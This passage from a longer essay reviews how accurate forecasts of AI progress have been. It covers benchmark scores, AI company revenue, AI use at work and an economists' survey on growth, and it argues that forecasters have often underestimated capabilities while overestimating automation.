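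METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

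The 2025 trial showed that people overestimated what early-2025 tools did for experts working in familiar code. Later results suggest that AI now speeds up at least some of this work, so the trial is poor evidence that people will keep overestimating AI.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the coming year. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so one would expect them to overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

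| Outcome | When people made the forecasts | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
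| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, which is about what unbiased forecasters would produce. The revenue forecast was far too low. This result counts most against the claim of systematic overestimation, because revenue depends on people and firms paying for AI.

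Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. That is still 28 percent too low, so the forecasters also underestimated growth.

But revenue measures what customers spend, not how much work AI does for them. Even $30.4 billion is only about a thousandth of American GDP, and some of the three companies' revenue comes from customers in other countries. A forecaster could underestimate revenue by half and still greatly overestimate how much work AI would take over.

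The forecast of public concern comes closest to testing beliefs about jobs. It was about three times too high, and some of the people with the highest forecasts had expected the effect on the job market to alarm the public. This is only weak evidence that respondents overestimated the effect on jobs, because other things also affect public concern and most respondents probably picked a round number without much thought.

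Epoch AI's article quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate pessimists predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except perhaps on revenue.

### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

The same groups opened a second survey for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Nobody can score the survey until the year ends, but forecasts that individuals published in January already show a pattern.

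Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the best measured model at the time could manage tasks of about five hours, and that the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By early March the prediction already looked too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

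AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's ability to write software on its own had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. But its earlier estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025 had been too high. A commenter on the group's review of its predictions found it strange that the two had diverged so much.

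The divergence is less surprising if research has weak links. A model that can handle a 20-hour coding task instead of a five-hour one doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish. The estimate may also have been a year early, since METR's work at Anthropic suggests a real acceleration by late 2026.

Models with high benchmark scores can also still fail to produce usable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of benchmark results. This is a small sample from one research group's office, but the tasks were the kind of work an employer would need AI to finish.

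### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A panel that answers many questions on a fixed schedule gives a fairer sample of forecasts than any list of famous predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. It includes more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 1,400 members of the public.

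The median expert on the panel expected generative AI to assist with 4 percent of American working hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. Surveys by Bick, Blandin and colleagues put the share at 4.1 percent in November 2024 and 5.7 percent in August 2025. If the share grew at a steady rate between the panel's forecasts for 2025 and 2027, it would not reach 5.7 percent until 2026, so AI use was running about a year ahead of the panel's forecast.

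That measurement is more than a year old. According to Census Bureau figures, the share of American firms that use AI rose by about 40 percent between November 2025 and October 2026. If the share of work hours assisted by AI has grown at the same rate, it is now about 8 percent, the level the panel expected in 2027. This is a rough estimate, and other measures are lower. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study reported 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week, which would make the panel's forecast almost exactly right.

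People still work the hours that AI assists with. If AI assisted with 18 percent of hours and made each of them 25 percent more productive, output would rise by 4.5 percent. The panel's jobs forecast, which can't be scored yet, is much more relevant to automation. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if earlier trends had continued.

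The panel's forecasts of what AI can do have been too cautious. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

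One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each, three in total. A difference of two or three problems can be luck, so the size of this error is weak evidence. But the error was in the same direction as in a tournament the institute held in 2022, when both superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension.

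Forecasters may still be extrapolating too cautiously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in spring 2026 of the longest software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected the length to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly the long-run rate since 2019, although the AI Futures Project thinks the trend has been faster since 2024.

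### A disputed question about scenarios

The panel's most quoted result came from a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance.

Critics objected first to the answer choices. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects AI to improve very little has no accurate option and must choose "slow". The institute replied that it had asked only for the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

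The second objection is that the institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. Suppose a respondent is 51 percent sure of an unmistakable leap in AI and 49 percent sure of almost no change. Nearly everyone on the panel would choose "rapid" in the first case, and almost no one would in the second. The respondent could reasonably answer 51 percent, the average of the two cases, or close to 100 percent, the more likely outcome. An answer of 23 percent is a probability only if respondents gave the average. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the wording of its report.

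Neither problem affects the panel's forecasts of working hours or benchmark scores, which have ordinary numerical answers.

### Separating capability from economic effect

Forecasts of economic growth in 2050 can differ because people disagree about how capable AI will be or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues designed a survey to separate these two disagreements. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts they invited finished it.

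Respondents first forecast the American economy as they expected it to develop. They then gave a probability to each of three scenarios for 2030, similar to the panel's, and forecast the economy again under each scenario. The scenarios described only what AI could do cheaply and reliably, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation or integration could delay its use.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5 percent for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is barely above the 2.4 percent average of the past five years, but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison.

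| Group | Annual growth in 2045–49, as expected | Annual growth in 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent is surprisingly low given the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. Machines could then do most of the essential tasks that slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, so something else would have to hold the economy back for 20 years. The economists most often cited the slow and uneven spread of technologies, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Because the forecast rests on the same few historical cases as the argument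 for slow diffusion, it can't serve as independent support for that argument.

If AI progressed rapidly, economists still expected a large fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62 percent now to 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI, and the rest of the fall mostly to ageing.

They then calculated how much each source contributed to the disagreement, and found that beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI mattered more than beliefs about the pace of AI progress. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds, for example, one percentage point to growth, moving from 7 to 20 percent changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. Two economists who both put the probability at 14 percent, but expect growth of 2.5 and 7 percent under rapid progress,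 differ by 0.63 points.

This result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive. It would also mean that better forecasts of benchmark scores will do little to settle the disagreement about automation.

However, the method probably exaggerates how much of the disagreement is about economics. The scenarios stop at 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. If one economist expects AI to level off after 2030 and another expects 20 more years of rapid improvement, their 2050 forecasts will differ because they disagree about AI, but the method counts this as a disagreement about economics. The same happens if two people interpret "surpasses humans in most tasks" differently. These problems should matter less for the 2030 forecasts, because the scenarios specify what AI can do by then.

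### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasts have erred in different directions depending on what they predicted. They have mostly been right or too low for benchmark scores, and too low for revenue and probably for AI use at work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Forecasts of time saved and workers replaced have been too high, including those in the first METR trial, the *AI 2027* estimate of how much AI would speed up research, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

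Only the last of these is strictly about automation. The claim that capability-based forecasts systematically overestimate automation therefore rests on a handful of cases, which people remember because they failed. Forecasts that machines would take over content moderation or flight booking get little attention because machines did take over much of that work. People are also more likely to remember a forecast by a Turing Award winner than one by a panel of 300 experts.

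A fair comparison must also score predictions of slow change, most of which cannot be judged yet. Acemoglu's productivity forecast runs into the 2030s, and Narayanan and Kapoor's covers decades. Some cautious forecasts have already failed, such as the one that put GPT-5.2's score five years away. Sceptics who underestimated what AI can do may still be right about jobs, but for reasons that have less to do with AI's limits than they thought.

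Mistakes about capability can also hide mistakes about diffusion. Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that AI would be able to do a certain job in 2034 and that firms would automate it a year later, in 2035. If AI can do the job in 2027 but firms still take until 2035 to automate it, the predicted automation date is right only because two errors cancel out. Capability arrived seven years early, and diffusion took eight years instead of one.

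The hidden error becomes visible when the forecaster updates in 2027. Seeing that AI can already do the job, they would bring the automation date forward to 2028 and be wrong by seven years. Forecasters who shortened their timelines after the surprises of early 2026 risk the same mistake if they kept an old assumption about how quickly firms adopt AI.

Forecasts can also put automation too late. Someone who assumed an eight-year lag based on the history of electricity would make this mistake if AI helped with its own integration. Researchers could find out whether forecasts are more often too early or too late by asking forecasters when AI will be able to do a task as well as a professional, and when firms will let it do half of that work without a person checking. Published forecasts rarely include both dates.
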